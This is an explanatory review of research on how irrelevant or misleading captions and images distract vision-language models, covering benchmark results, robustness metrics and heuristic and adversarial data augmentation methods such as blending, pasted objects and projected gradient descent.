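# Heuristic and adversarial data augmentation for making vision-language models robust to distracting inputs

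## What distracting inputs are and how training on altered data is meant to help

A vision-language model (VLM), often called a multimodal large language model, is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. VLMs often answer a question about an image correctly but get it wrong when an unrelated sentence, object or second image is added to the input. One remedy is to train the model on altered copies of its training examples that add distracting material but keep the same correct answer. Developers alter the examples either by following a fixed rule (heuristic augmentation) or by searching for changes that make the model fail (adversarial augmentation).

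In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a typical failure. They showed seven openly available VLMs a photograph of a shop full of straw hats and asked which color appears on only one hat, offering red, blue, beige and black. The picture alone is enough to tell that the answer is red. They then added a caption about the shop's shelves and counters, which lists white, blue, green, beige and black among the hat colors. The caption doesn't give enough information to answer the question, but it names all three wrong options and omits the right one. Several models that had answered correctly from the picture now chose a wrong color.

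### How irrelevant content reaches the answer

A VLM processes the caption and the picture together, with nothing in its basic design to separate them. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns them into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent patches or words inside the model. The words of the question become embeddings too. The seven models that Zhou and colleagues tested use different encoders and resize images differently, but all of them place the image and text embeddings in one sequence, which a single language model processes. A caption or a second photograph adds more embeddings to that sequence.

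The language model works through that sequence in layers. In each layer a step called attention updates every position with a weighted average of information from other positions. The weights add up to one, so anything new in the sequence takes weight away from what was there before. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, write this down as a share. Let Z_orig be the sum of the exponentiated attention scores of the original image and question, and Z_added the same sum for the irrelevant text. The original material then keeps

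λ = Z_orig / (Z_orig + Z_added)

of the weight. The output of the step is about λ times the old output plus (1 − λ) times whatever the added text contributes. With sums of 9 and 3, the picture and the question keep three quarters of their influence.

If the rest of the network responds roughly linearly, the model's preference between two answers should shift in the same way. Wang and colleagues measured that preference as a margin, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", with and without a random Wikipedia passage. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, on yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains, the margin with the passage was close to 0.55 times the original margin minus 1.05. The model therefore tended to keep answering "yes" only if the original margin was above about 1.9, or odds of nearly seven to one. The straight line fits well, but this is weaker evidence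 for the attention account specifically, because the derivation assumes that the scores of the original tokens (the word pieces and image patches in the sequence) hardly change, and other mechanisms could also shrink margins.

Length explains only part of the damage. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the true caption with content-free filler of the same length, the models lost an average of 3.6% of their correct answers, down from 7.8%. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control with pictures in *Back to the Question*. Five irrelevant photographs lowered the accuracy of three models by an average of 13.3 points, while five black rectangles of the same size lowered it by 3.2.

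Huynh and colleagues also traced how distracting images affect the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-VL. The position from which the model produces its answer puts more than 90% of its attention on text, so a distracting image must influence the answer largely through the text. Blocking the connections from distractor images to text in layers 9 to 17 fixed 47% of the failures and made 5% of the correct answers wrong. Blocking the connections between images in the same layers, a remedy proposed earlier, fixed 10% and made 57% wrong. The irrelevant image seems to first alter the model's representation of the question, which then leads to the error. Text and images may also compete for attention in different ways, at least in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that each additional irrelevant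 sentence drew more attention away from the rest of the prompt, whereas images after the first drew hardly any more.

### Corruptions, irrelevant distractors and misleading ones

Researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to quite different kinds of alterations, or perturbations. A corruption degrades the input without adding new meaning. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies twenty corruptions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, most at five levels of severity. These can make an object harder to see, but they do not suggest a wrong answer. A distractor is added visual or textual content that is irrelevant to the question and leaves the correct answer unchanged. The evidence remains visible, so a model can perceive everything it needs and still reason from the irrelevant content.

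Some distractors are merely irrelevant, while others point to a particular wrong answer. The second kind can lower accuracy far more, so a single average for "irrelevant text" would hide the difference. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) added two kinds of text before multiple-choice questions about what a picture shows. On one image set, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 95.3% to 93.4% with unrelated scientific facts, and to 43.5% with descriptions that tied a wrong option to the picture.

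A distractor can mislead without being false. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the original picture puzzle is 2005 − 205 = 1300 + butterfly, where the butterfly stands for 500. The edit draws a red oval around 205 and writes "= 200 + 5" beneath it. The note is true but doesn't help solve the puzzle, and it could lead the solver to answer 205. Cai and colleagues instead used descriptions that make false claims about the picture. Strictly speaking, such text is conflicting evidence, and whether a model should ignore it depends on the task. If the question is what the picture shows, the model should rely on the picture, but a user who adds a genuine correction would want the model to use it.

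A distracting input can also be false without being relevant to the question. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues give the example of "The Earth is actually flat" placed before a question about whether an object is scratchy or shiny. Their benchmark counts both contradictory information and irrelevant details as textual distraction, so its headline figures cannot separate the two effects.

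A semantic adversarial distractor is visible, meaningful material that someone writes or selects to mislead a model. It differs from the older adversarial examples of computer vision, which are changes to pixel values, usually too small for a person to notice.

### The correct answer must not change

An altered copy helps only if its answer is still correct. If a photograph shows a cat to the right of a laptop, the answer to "Is the cat on the right side of the laptop?" is "yes". Mirroring the photograph makes that answer wrong, and if it is kept, training will penalize the model for answering correctly. *Self-Aug* (2025) lists this case and others. Inverting the colors makes the original answer to a question about green beans wrong, and a random mask can hide one of the people the model has to count.

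Augmentation for visual question answering has always had the problem that altering an image can make the answer to a question about it wrong. *Pythia v0.1* (2018), the winning entry in that year's visual question answering challenge, mirrored its training images and swapped the words "left" and "right" in the questions and answers. The swap corrects questions about position, but not questions about the writing on a shop sign, which mirroring reverses. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, state the general requirement that the image, question and answer remain correct as a set. The same alteration can therefore be safe for one question about an image and unsafe for another. For example, rotation can change the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" but not to "Is there an elephant in the room?" (*Questioning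 the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, 2025).

Added content can make an example faulty. Pasting a second dog into a picture changes the answer to "How many dogs are there?" Placing a second photograph beside the first makes "Where is the wineglass?" ambiguous if both contain one. Huynh and colleagues discard candidate pictures that could support an answer by themselves, using existing annotations or a VLM to check. Added captions also need checking. Zhou and colleagues retrieved captions by text similarity for one of their test sets, had a language model audit them, and discarded 9.6%. Most of the discarded captions asserted a wrong option, and the rest gave away the right one. In training data, giving away the answer is the subtler fault, because it rewards the model for using the caption it should learn to ignore. Manual checking takes a lot of work and can remove many examples.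 Sun and colleagues began with 800 image-question pairs and had 506 left after people inspected the edits.

Some augmentation changes the answer on purpose. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023), a survey, describes methods that mask an object in a picture, such as a sheep, and give the same question a new answer. These examples teach a model to change its answer when the evidence changes, while altered copies that keep the original answer teach it to ignore irrelevant changes.

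### Training on altered copies

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on more examples, adjusting its weights to make the desired answers more likely. Data augmentation adds altered copies of those examples. Suppose the training set includes the hat photograph alone, with a sentence about volcanoes, and with the misleading caption, and the correct answer is "red" each time. A model that follows the caption does badly on the third copy, so training pushes it to rely on information that leads to "red" in all three cases. The picture is the obvious candidate.

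A model trained on altered copies may instead learn a shortcut, such as skipping the first sentence of every prompt or ignoring captions altogether. To guard against the second, Zhou and colleagues mix in questions that only the caption can answer. Cai and colleagues include text-based questions paired with an irrelevant picture, as well as ordinary questions about images. A shortcut may look like success if the test uses the same perturbation family as the training, meaning alterations made with the same recipe. Shortcuts are much less likely to work on a held-out family, which appears in testing but never in training.

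A heuristic perturbation follows a fixed or random rule that does not depend on the model being trained. Cai and colleagues prepend facts or misleading descriptions to visual questions, and attach an unrelated photograph or a blank canvas to textual ones. Such rules take little compute to apply and people can inspect the results, but they cover only the distractions their designers thought of.

An adversarial perturbation is chosen to raise the model's error. In the same work, Cai and colleagues use a variant of projected gradient descent to alter the embeddings of the irrelevant material. The model's gradients show how each small change to the input would affect the error, and the method shifts the embeddings in directions that raise it. They also penalize the model for answering differently on the original and the altered copy. Adversarial perturbation can expose weaknesses that nobody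 listed in advance, but the altered embeddings need not correspond to any sentence or picture that a user could supply.

Training data is sometimes called "adversarial" even when the model being trained had no influence on it. Zhou and colleagues, for example, train on "adversarial captions" written by another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to argue for the wrong option most easily confused with the correct one. These captions are semantic adversarial distractors, but Zhou and colleagues do not search for the ones that fool the model being trained.

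### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, and accuracy under perturbation is the same share on altered ones. Relative robustness is accuracy under perturbation divided by clean accuracy. These three measures can be calculated from total scores alone. Two others compare the model's answers to each question with and without the distractor. The prediction change rate is the share of all questions on which the answer changes, whether or not it was right. The conditional flip rate is the share of questions answered wrongly with the distractor, among those the model answers correctly without it.

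Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Adding an irrelevant sentence changes 12 of those right answers to wrong ones, 11 wrong answers to right ones, and 9 other wrong answers to different wrong ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Accuracy under perturbation | (60 − 12 + 11) / 100 | 59% |
| Relative robustness | 59 / 60 | 98% |
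| Prediction change rate | (12 + 11 + 9) / 100 | 32% |
| Conditional flip rate | 12 / 60 | 20% |

Going by relative robustness, the sentence did next to nothing. Yet the model has lost one in five of the answers it had right.

In real models too, average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Adding captions to the picture questions of Zhou and colleagues lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B only from 46% to 45%, but 128 of its 941 correct answers (13.6%) became wrong and 107 wrong ones became right. Wang and colleagues saw the same model's accuracy rise by 0.1 points on another benchmark while 9.0% of its answers changed. To test models on text alone, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put thousands of nonsense words in front of exam questions. The average accuracy of GPT-4.1 on one exam did not change, but on the worst-hit tenth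 of the questions it fell by 19.7 points, after a correction for chance variation between runs.

Papers use different names for these measures. Wang and colleagues call the prediction change rate the "flip rate", Zhou and colleagues call the conditional flip rate the "distraction rate", and Sun and colleagues report "retention", which is one minus the conditional flip rate. Huynh and colleagues add circular accuracy, a multiple-choice score that counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the options.

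Each of these measures can make a model look more robust than it is. Relative robustness improves when clean accuracy falls. A model that goes from 80% clean and 68% perturbed accuracy to 70% clean and 68% perturbed raises its score from 85% to 97%, although it answers no more distracted questions correctly. A model that always picks option A has a prediction change rate and a conditional flip rate of zero. The conditional flip rate can also improve when clean accuracy falls, because it excludes questions that the model gets wrong without the distractor. In the example above, it could fall from 15% to about 3% if all the lost clean answers were ones that the distractor used to flip. The number of questions counted also differs by model, from 941 for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 1,810 for the stronger InternVL3-8B on the same test, so two models' conditional flip rates describe different sets of questions.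 These rates also include flips that any extra text would have caused, so the content-free filler used by Zhou and colleagues is a useful control.

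## How much distraction lowers the accuracy of existing models

Models not trained to resist distractors usually lose a few percentage points of accuracy when irrelevant material is added, and some lose more than ten. The loss depends on the model, how difficult the questions are for it, and whether the added material points to a wrong answer.

### Distractors drawn into the picture

In June 2026, Sun and colleagues released Distract-Bench, a test of whether models can ignore irrelevant content inside a picture. The questions come from MathVision and MathVista, which test mathematical reasoning, and MMMU, which covers many academic subjects. Annotators made 100 examples by hand, with distractors that had to be true but could hint at a wrong answer. For the other pictures, GPT-5.5 looked up three relevant handmade examples and wrote instructions for a similar edit, which the image generator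 GPT-Image2 carried out. After people checked every picture, 506 questions remained.

The test includes several reasoning models, which developers trained further to write out intermediate steps before answering. The first five in the table below are based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Model | Original accuracy | With distractor | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
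| MMR1 (reasoning) | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| MM-Eureka (reasoning) | 81.6% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
| R1-OneVision (reasoning) | 71.9% | 61.3% | 10.7 |
| Vision-R1 (reasoning) | 77.1% | 66.0% | 11.1 |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning) | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (reasoning) | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

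Qwen3-VL-8B lost a net six questions out of 506. A loss that small could come from incidental changes made by the image generator, even though people checked the images. The larger losses are harder to explain that way. The models' written answers also suggest that the distractors cause errors. GPT-5 mentions the distractor in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its correct ones. Some of those wrong answers would have been wrong anyway, and a mention can be harmless, since Qwen3-VL-8B mentions the distractor in 35.0% of its correct answers.

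### Reasoning models lose more to distractors but not to corruptions

All six reasoning models in the table lost more accuracy than their base models. Sun and colleagues also tested these pairs on corrupted pictures, using eight benchmarks, and the gap nearly disappeared. For 91.1% of the questions that both models in a pair answered correctly with the clean picture, either both were still right with the corrupted picture or both were wrong.

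They then repeated the comparison on the 506 source questions of Distract-Bench, to rule out differences between question sets as the cause. The base models' relative robustness was on average 1.3 points lower than the reasoning models' under corruptions, but 5.0 points higher with distractors. Sun and colleagues conclude that distractors and corruptions expose different weaknesses.

The averages support this finding better than the question-by-question results do. Agreement within pairs on these questions was almost the same under corruptions (84.5%) and with distractors (82.3%). Five of the six reasoning models also share one base, so the finding comes from only two base models. Still, all six gaps in relative robustness are in the same direction.

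The extra training that produced the reasoning models left their resistance to corruptions roughly unchanged but made them more easily distracted, which suggests that resisting corruptions and ignoring distractors are separate abilities. Training on blurred and noisy pictures alone may therefore do little to help models ignore distractors. This is an inference, since Sun and colleagues trained no models. A benchmark can show how much accuracy a model loses and which inputs cause the loss, but finding a way to reduce it requires training copies of one model on different data and comparing them.

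Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions*, found that giving LLaVA-7B an image encoder already trained to resist tiny adversarial pixel changes hardly helped it with meaningful distractors. With an irrelevant picture beside the original, accuracy fell by 3.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary encoder. But the model with the new encoder started from a lower accuracy and also ended lower, at 63.6% against 64.3%. With irrelevant written hints, it lost slightly more than the ordinary version, 4.3 points against 3.7.

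### What makes a visual distractor worse

*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* varies the distractors one property at a time. Its test collection, Idis, includes 4,050 photographs, each with a single main object that the model must place in one of nine categories. An image generator added one to four other objects to each photograph. Some fit the correct category, such as a birdcage beside a bird. Others fit a wrong category, such as a birdcage beside a vehicle, or none of the nine, such as a television.

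Objects from a wrong category lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models the most, while objects from the right category did little or no harm. Accuracy also fell as the number of objects grew. Huynh and colleagues measured a decline with whole irrelevant pictures in all three of their models on all five benchmarks. Larger objects also lowered accuracy more. When the Idis researchers pasted in objects at three fixed sizes, the accuracy of R1-OneVision fell from 92.9% with small objects to 88.3% with large ones, and that of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking fell from 96.1% to 94.0%.

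Some of these errors may come from the wording of the question, which asks for the "main object". A large enough distractor can make the answer debatable. In one example, the picture contains a ray (the fish) and a tire, and the model answers "vehicle" because the tire is more prominent.

The researchers counted the visual features named in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's written reasoning and calculated the share that belonged to distractors. Accuracy was above 97% when that share was below 20%, and close to zero when it was above 50%. Accuracy rose when they stopped the final answer from attending directly to the words about distractors, so those words seem to influence the answer rather than just justify one the model had already reached.

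### Weaker models are easier to distract with captions

MoGround (Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) is a dataset that tests how an irrelevant caption affects answers to questions about a picture, and how an irrelevant picture affects answers to questions about a text. The result is meaningful only if the answer is available from just one of the two. Zhou and colleagues therefore had a strong model, either Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer each candidate question once with the picture, once with the caption, and once with both. They kept a picture question only if the model was right with the picture and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. They applied the same rule to text questions, with the picture and caption swapped.

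Of 14,373 candidates, 3,671 passed the filter. Two annotators checked a sample of 250 and confirmed that the answer was in only one place for 97.6% and 96.8% of them. The filter probably makes the dataset a little too easy, because it removed questions where a caption misled the strong model, even though these were clear cases of distraction.

Adding the caption changed between 3.4% (InternVL3-8B) and 13.6% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of correct answers to wrong ones. On average, the seven models were distracted more often on charts (11.3%) and radiology images (10.5%) than on photographs (6.8%). The models that were worst at answering from the picture alone tended to be the most easily distracted. Zhou and colleagues fitted one line to 70 combinations of model, subject area and modality (picture or text):

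distraction rate ≈ 27 − 0.26 × accuracy from the relevant modality alone

Both quantities are percentages. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly without the distractor should lose about 3.6% of those answers, and one that answers 50% correctly should lose about 14%. The correlation is −0.90, partly because nearly all the models answered the text questions in the main dataset perfectly with or without a picture. For picture questions alone, the correlation is −0.82. Zhou and colleagues also made the pictures gradually smaller. This lowered each model's accuracy, and distraction rose along roughly the same line. Differences between models, such as their training data, therefore cannot fully explain the relationship between accuracy and distraction.

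The distraction rate counts only questions that the model gets right without the distractor, so the relation is not true by definition. But a weaker model's correct answers are more fragile. Zhou and colleagues measured the margin between the correct option and the best wrong one before adding a caption. When they compared a question whose answer later flipped with one whose answer didn't, the flipped one had the smaller margin about 87% of the time. Some fragile answers may be lucky guesses. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 46% on the four-option picture questions, which is what a model would score if it knew 28% of the answers and guessed the rest. In that case, almost two in five of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

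Zhou and colleagues also tested two newer proprietary models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on a harder set, for which a person wrote captions to tempt the reader towards a wrong option. Given only the pictures, Gemini answered 87% of the questions correctly and Claude 95%. Adding the captions flipped 9.1% of Gemini's correct answers and 11.7% of Claude's, compared with an average of 27.4% for the seven open models. But this set has only 63 picture questions, so the rates represent about 5 flips out of 55 and 7 out of 60, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 4% to 20% and 6% to 22%.

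Zhou and colleagues say that both models' results match what the relation predicts. But the fitted line, which comes from easier questions, predicts distraction rates of about 4% and 2%, and the more accurate model was distracted slightly more often. The two models' rates were also not clearly lower than those of the best small open models, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which were both 11.3%. These results show that distraction persists in newer proprietary models, but they are too few to show whether it is declining.

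### Whether text distracts more than images

Liu and colleagues concluded that text distracts models more than images do. They started from ScienceQA, a set of science questions that may come with a picture or a written hint, and made 8,100 altered versions. Averaged over the 15 models with complete results, accuracy fell by 5.1 points when they added a hint to a question that had none, and by 2.5 points when they inserted distracting text into an existing hint. It fell by 1.5 points when they added a picture to a question without one, and by 0.3 points when they added to an existing picture.

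Individual models varied widely around the last average. Most lost a few points, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two reasoning models gained more than six. An unrelated picture provides no evidence about the answer, so the gains probably came from something else, such as the larger size of the combined image.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on RealWorldQA, a different set of questions about pictures. For two of the three models they describe, an extra image lowered accuracy more than extra text did. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 62.1% with extra text and to 57.0% with an extra image. LLaVA's fell from 56.5% to 54.4% with text and to 47.8% with an image. GPT-4o's fell from 61.3% to about 58% in both cases.

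The results disagree partly because the text and the pictures were not equally misleading. The ScienceQA hints included false and contradictory statements, while the pictures were mostly landscapes, abstract art, everyday objects and the like. For the reasoning model VL-Rethinker, contradictory and misleading hints did the most harm and irrelevant hints did none. This ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, because Liu and colleagues report that 2.9% of the model's answers went from right to wrong, too few to produce the 5.75-point drop they also report. Some models, including InternVL2 and LLaVA, had also been trained on ScienceQA, which may have made them look more robust on it.

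Distraction also depends on how difficult the questions are. Zhou and colleagues found that pictures caused almost no distraction in their main dataset because its text questions were too easy. They therefore built a second dataset from existing benchmarks, with picture questions that require some knowledge of the world and reading-comprehension questions from exams. The table shows the accuracy and conditional flip rates of two models.

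| Model and dataset | Correct from picture alone | Flipped by a caption | Correct from text alone | Flipped by a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, main | 46% | 13.6% | 99% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, second | 85% | 5.3% | 66% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, main | 87% | 5.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, second | 90% | 2.8% | 91% | 0.7% |

On the main dataset, LLaVA-1.5-7B seems to be distracted almost entirely by text. On the second dataset, where it finds the text questions harder than the picture questions, pictures distract it more than text does. A study that used only one of these datasets could therefore conclude that either text or pictures distract the model more, depending on which dataset it used.

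Whether pictures or captions distract more also depends on the model. On the second dataset, pictures were the greater distraction for four of the seven models and captions for two, while InternVL3-8B showed no clear difference. In general, models were more distractible in the modality they were worse at, with a correlation of 0.86 across the seven. Accuracy does not fully explain the pattern, however, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B was about equally good at both kinds of question, yet captions flipped its answers four times as often as pictures did.

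Added text and added images also affect the models' written reasoning differently. The mathematical part of Idis places extra figures beside a diagram or adds true but unnecessary sentences to the question. When the number of added sentences rose from one to four, the average reasoning of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking grew from 2,558 to 3,181 words, and nearly every response discussed the additions. Extra figures also lowered accuracy, but only about a quarter of the responses mentioned them, and the reasoning did not get longer. Mathematical expressions written inside the picture had effects similar to those of extra figures, so the effect of distracting text can depend on whether it appears in the question or in the picture.

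There is therefore no general ranking of the two. Developers deciding which distractors to train on would need to test their own model in both directions, using questions of similar difficulty and equally misleading distractors.

### Instructions and longer reasoning are not enough

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant material. Zhou and colleagues added a sentence warning that the caption might be irrelevant and that the model should judge from the image if the two disagreed. Averaged over the seven models, the warning increased distraction by 10% on the main dataset and 4% on the set with handwritten captions, relative to the rates without it. Distraction barely changed on the second dataset. A decoding method that favors whatever the picture adds to the prediction cut distraction by 27% on the main dataset and 19% on the handwritten set, but did not help on the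 second dataset. Only their own remedy, fine-tuning, helped on all three.

Liu and colleagues had mixed results with a similar instruction. It lowered the accuracy of CogVLM2 in all four kinds of test and made little difference to Qwen2-VL-7B in most of them. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B on questions with an added picture from 63.3% to 73.8%. But the model also scored 63.3% on those questions without the picture, so the picture had not lowered its accuracy. The instruction must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the task clearer.

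*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* reports small gains from more specific instructions. Telling the models to identify the main object and reason only from its features raised accuracy on Idis photographs by 0.5 to 1.2 points. A similar instruction raised accuracy by 1.8 to 4.0 points on photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, such as a waterbird on land, but two of the four models became slightly less accurate when the background matched the bird.

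In tests by Zhou and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning increased distraction by 57% on the main dataset, 20% on the handwritten captions and 158% on the second dataset. On the second dataset, LLaVA-OneVision's distracted answers rose from 5 to 37. These small models had to finish within 256 tokens, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason at length. But the reasoning models in Distract-Bench had such training and still lost more accuracy than their base models. On Idis, Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate with a high thinking budget than with a low one.

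## How heuristic and adversarial training perturbations are generated

Suppose a training photograph shows a red mug to the left of a white plate on a kitchen table. The question is "What color is the mug to the left of the plate?", and the options are red, blue, green and yellow. Heuristic and adversarial augmentation both have to alter this example while keeping "red" the correct answer.

### Degrading the picture

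Gaussian noise is made by adding a random number to every pixel value. The designer chooses the standard deviation, σ, which determines how grainy the picture looks. *RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses σ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on pixel values between 0 and 1. At 0.2 the noise is obvious, but a person can still make out what the question is about. *RECAP* also compresses pictures as JPEG files at quality 70, 30 and 10. At 70 the picture is almost indistinguishable from the original, and at 10 it is full of visible blocks. The paper uses these perturbations only to test models, but the same code could produce training copies. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, and the designer sets the radius.

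These perturbations don't change the color of a red mug, but they can remove the evidence a model needs to answer a question about it. If the question were about small print on the mug, a strong blur would make the print unreadable, and training on the blurred copy would reward the model for guessing. Covering parts of the picture carries the same risk. Kang and colleagues divide the picture into a 14-by-14 grid and replace 10% or 30% of the 196 squares with gray. If the mug fills two squares, the 30% version hides it completely about 9% of the time.

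Severity is hard to compare across types of perturbation. In *STRONG-VLA*, which trains models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to score all types from 0 to 1. For noise, the score is the size of the change divided by the size of the original image, with both treated as vectors of pixel values. For covered areas, it is the share of the image covered; for rotation, the angle divided by the largest angle allowed; and for inserted text, the number of junk tokens divided by the length of the instruction. Training starts with mild perturbations and gradually allows more severe ones, while increasing the share of altered examples.

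A shared scale helps with scheduling, but perturbations with the same score can differ in difficulty. If the pixel values of the mug photograph have a root-mean-square of 0.5, noise with σ = 0.1 scores about 0.2, and so does covering a fifth of the picture. The mug is still easy to recognize through the noise, but the covered fifth might contain the mug.

Applying a single corruption produces rather uniform copies of an image. AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019, adds variety by chaining random operations. It usually applies three separate chains to the image, each with one to three operations such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of color levels. It then averages the three results with random weights and blends the average with the original. The designer chooses the operations, the length of the chains and how strong each operation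 can be.

AugMix suits a classifier that only has to label an image "mug", but it can change the correct answer to a question about the mug's color. One of its operations, solarizing, inverts pixel values above a threshold. With the threshold at 128 on a 0–255 scale, a red pixel with RGB values (200, 30, 30) becomes (55, 30, 30), a very dark brown. Blending the result with the original image softens the change but doesn't guarantee that the mug still looks red.

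Rotating an image can change the correct answer to a question about position, but the risk depends on the angle. *Vision Matters* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) rotates images by up to about 15 degrees in either direction to make models less dependent on the exact orientation of diagrams. A mug directly to the left of a plate would still be on the left after such a rotation. If the mug were almost directly above the plate and only slightly to the left, the same rotation could move it to the right.

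### Adding pictures and objects

Li and colleagues also add unrelated pictures in two ways, and choose one of their three alterations at random for each image. One way is to join a random picture to the original, side by side. In the mug example, the added picture might be a photograph of a beach. The designer has to decide where the second picture comes from, how large it is and which side it goes on. Li and colleagues' formula puts the original first. If it always comes first, a model could learn to ignore the right half of every wide picture, which would not help it with distractors anywhere else. An added picture with another mug and plate would make the question ambiguous, and joining the pictures can also change the answer to a question about a position in the whole picture, such as "on the far right".

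The other way is to blend the two pictures, pixel by pixel:

blended picture = w × original + (1 − w) × unrelated picture

The original image has a weight w between 0.8 and 0.95, so it remains dominant. For example, blending a red pixel (200, 30, 30) with a pure blue pixel (0, 0, 255) gives a dark crimson (160, 24, 75) at w = 0.8, but a purple of about (100, 15, 143) at w = 0.5. The limits on w therefore help keep the original answer valid, although a question about two similar shades or faint lettering could still become unanswerable. At these weights, the second image also acts more like noise than like an object the model might mistake for evidence.

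Huynh and colleagues keep the pictures separate and pass them to the model as a sequence. They turn each training question into five versions, with zero, one, two, four and eight distractor images. In their test sets, they change "How many organs are in the image?" to "How many organs are there?" in every version, including the one with a single image, because the original wording makes no sense with six images. When a question refers to a colored box drawn on the picture, they draw boxes on the distractors too, since otherwise the box would reveal which picture matters. If the VLM check finds that any picture in a set is enough to answer the question by itself, they pick a new set, up to 15 times.

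A smaller alteration is to paste an object into the original picture. Kang and colleagues paste one of 50 unrelated icons into a random corner at 40 by 40 pixels, without covering anything the question needs. Because the icon's size is fixed, the severity of the alteration depends on the size of the picture. The icon fills 1.4% of a 336 by 336 pixel picture, but less than 0.2% of a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel one. The designer could instead set the icon's size as a percentage of the picture, and could choose objects more related to the question, such as a blue bowl. A blue mug would be even more distracting, but if it landed to the left of the plate, the question would have two answers.

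Sun and colleagues include such precautions in their image-editing instructions. The distractor must not be part of any correct solution method, show a value equal to the correct answer, or cover, alter or label any fact the solver needs. These rules are for a test set, but they would suit training data equally well.

### Adding text, and adding pictures to text questions

For the mug question, an unrelated fact like those Cai and colleagues add might be "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain," and a misleading description might be "The picture shows a blue mug." The designer chooses the source of the sentences, their length and position, and how strongly they suggest a wrong option. A program that draws facts at random can accidentally reveal the answer, as in "Ripe tomatoes are red." The program can easily reject sentences that contain the correct option, but if it still allows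 those that contain wrong options, the model could learn to choose whichever color the text leaves out. Mentioning the correct color in some harmless sentences would prevent this.

Random edits to existing words take less work but are harder to control. *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships* (Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen, 2024) describes three ways augmenting picture-caption training pairs can fail. The altered caption may no longer match the picture, may be too similar to the original to add anything, or may look unlike real data. In the paper's measurements, simple word edits and random changes to color and geometry both made captions and pictures match less well. In the mug example, deleting "to the left of the plate" would do no harm if there were only one mug, but would make the question ambiguous if there were two.

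For questions about text, the picture is the distraction. Suppose the sentence "A red mug stands to the left of a white plate" replaces the photograph, and the question stays the same. The program then attaches an irrelevant picture. A blank canvas can't change the answer, but it does little to train the model to ignore meaningful content. A photograph does more, provided it doesn't show another mug beside a plate. Cai and colleagues attach a picture of random pixels even in the version they treat as the original. Their comparisons for text questions therefore measure how much worse the model does with a real or blank picture than with random pixels, and don't measure how it would do with no picture.

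### Searching for the worst change

Heuristic augmentation trains the model on whatever alterations the program happens to draw. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging alteration within a limit and trains on that. The standard objective is

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the input, y the correct answer and θ the model's weights. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. The perturbation δ is a list of changes to individual numbers in the input, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest change allowed to any one of them. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

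Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large neural network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It has four parts:

1. Start from a small random change. The slope at the original input can be misleading, and a random start makes the search less dependent on it.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss rises as each input number increases.
3. Move the change in the direction that raises the loss.
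4. Project the change back into the allowed range. When the limit applies to each number separately, this simply means clipping every number to between −ε and ε.

The program repeats the last three parts a set number of times. (The name says "descent", although here the procedure climbs towards a higher loss.)

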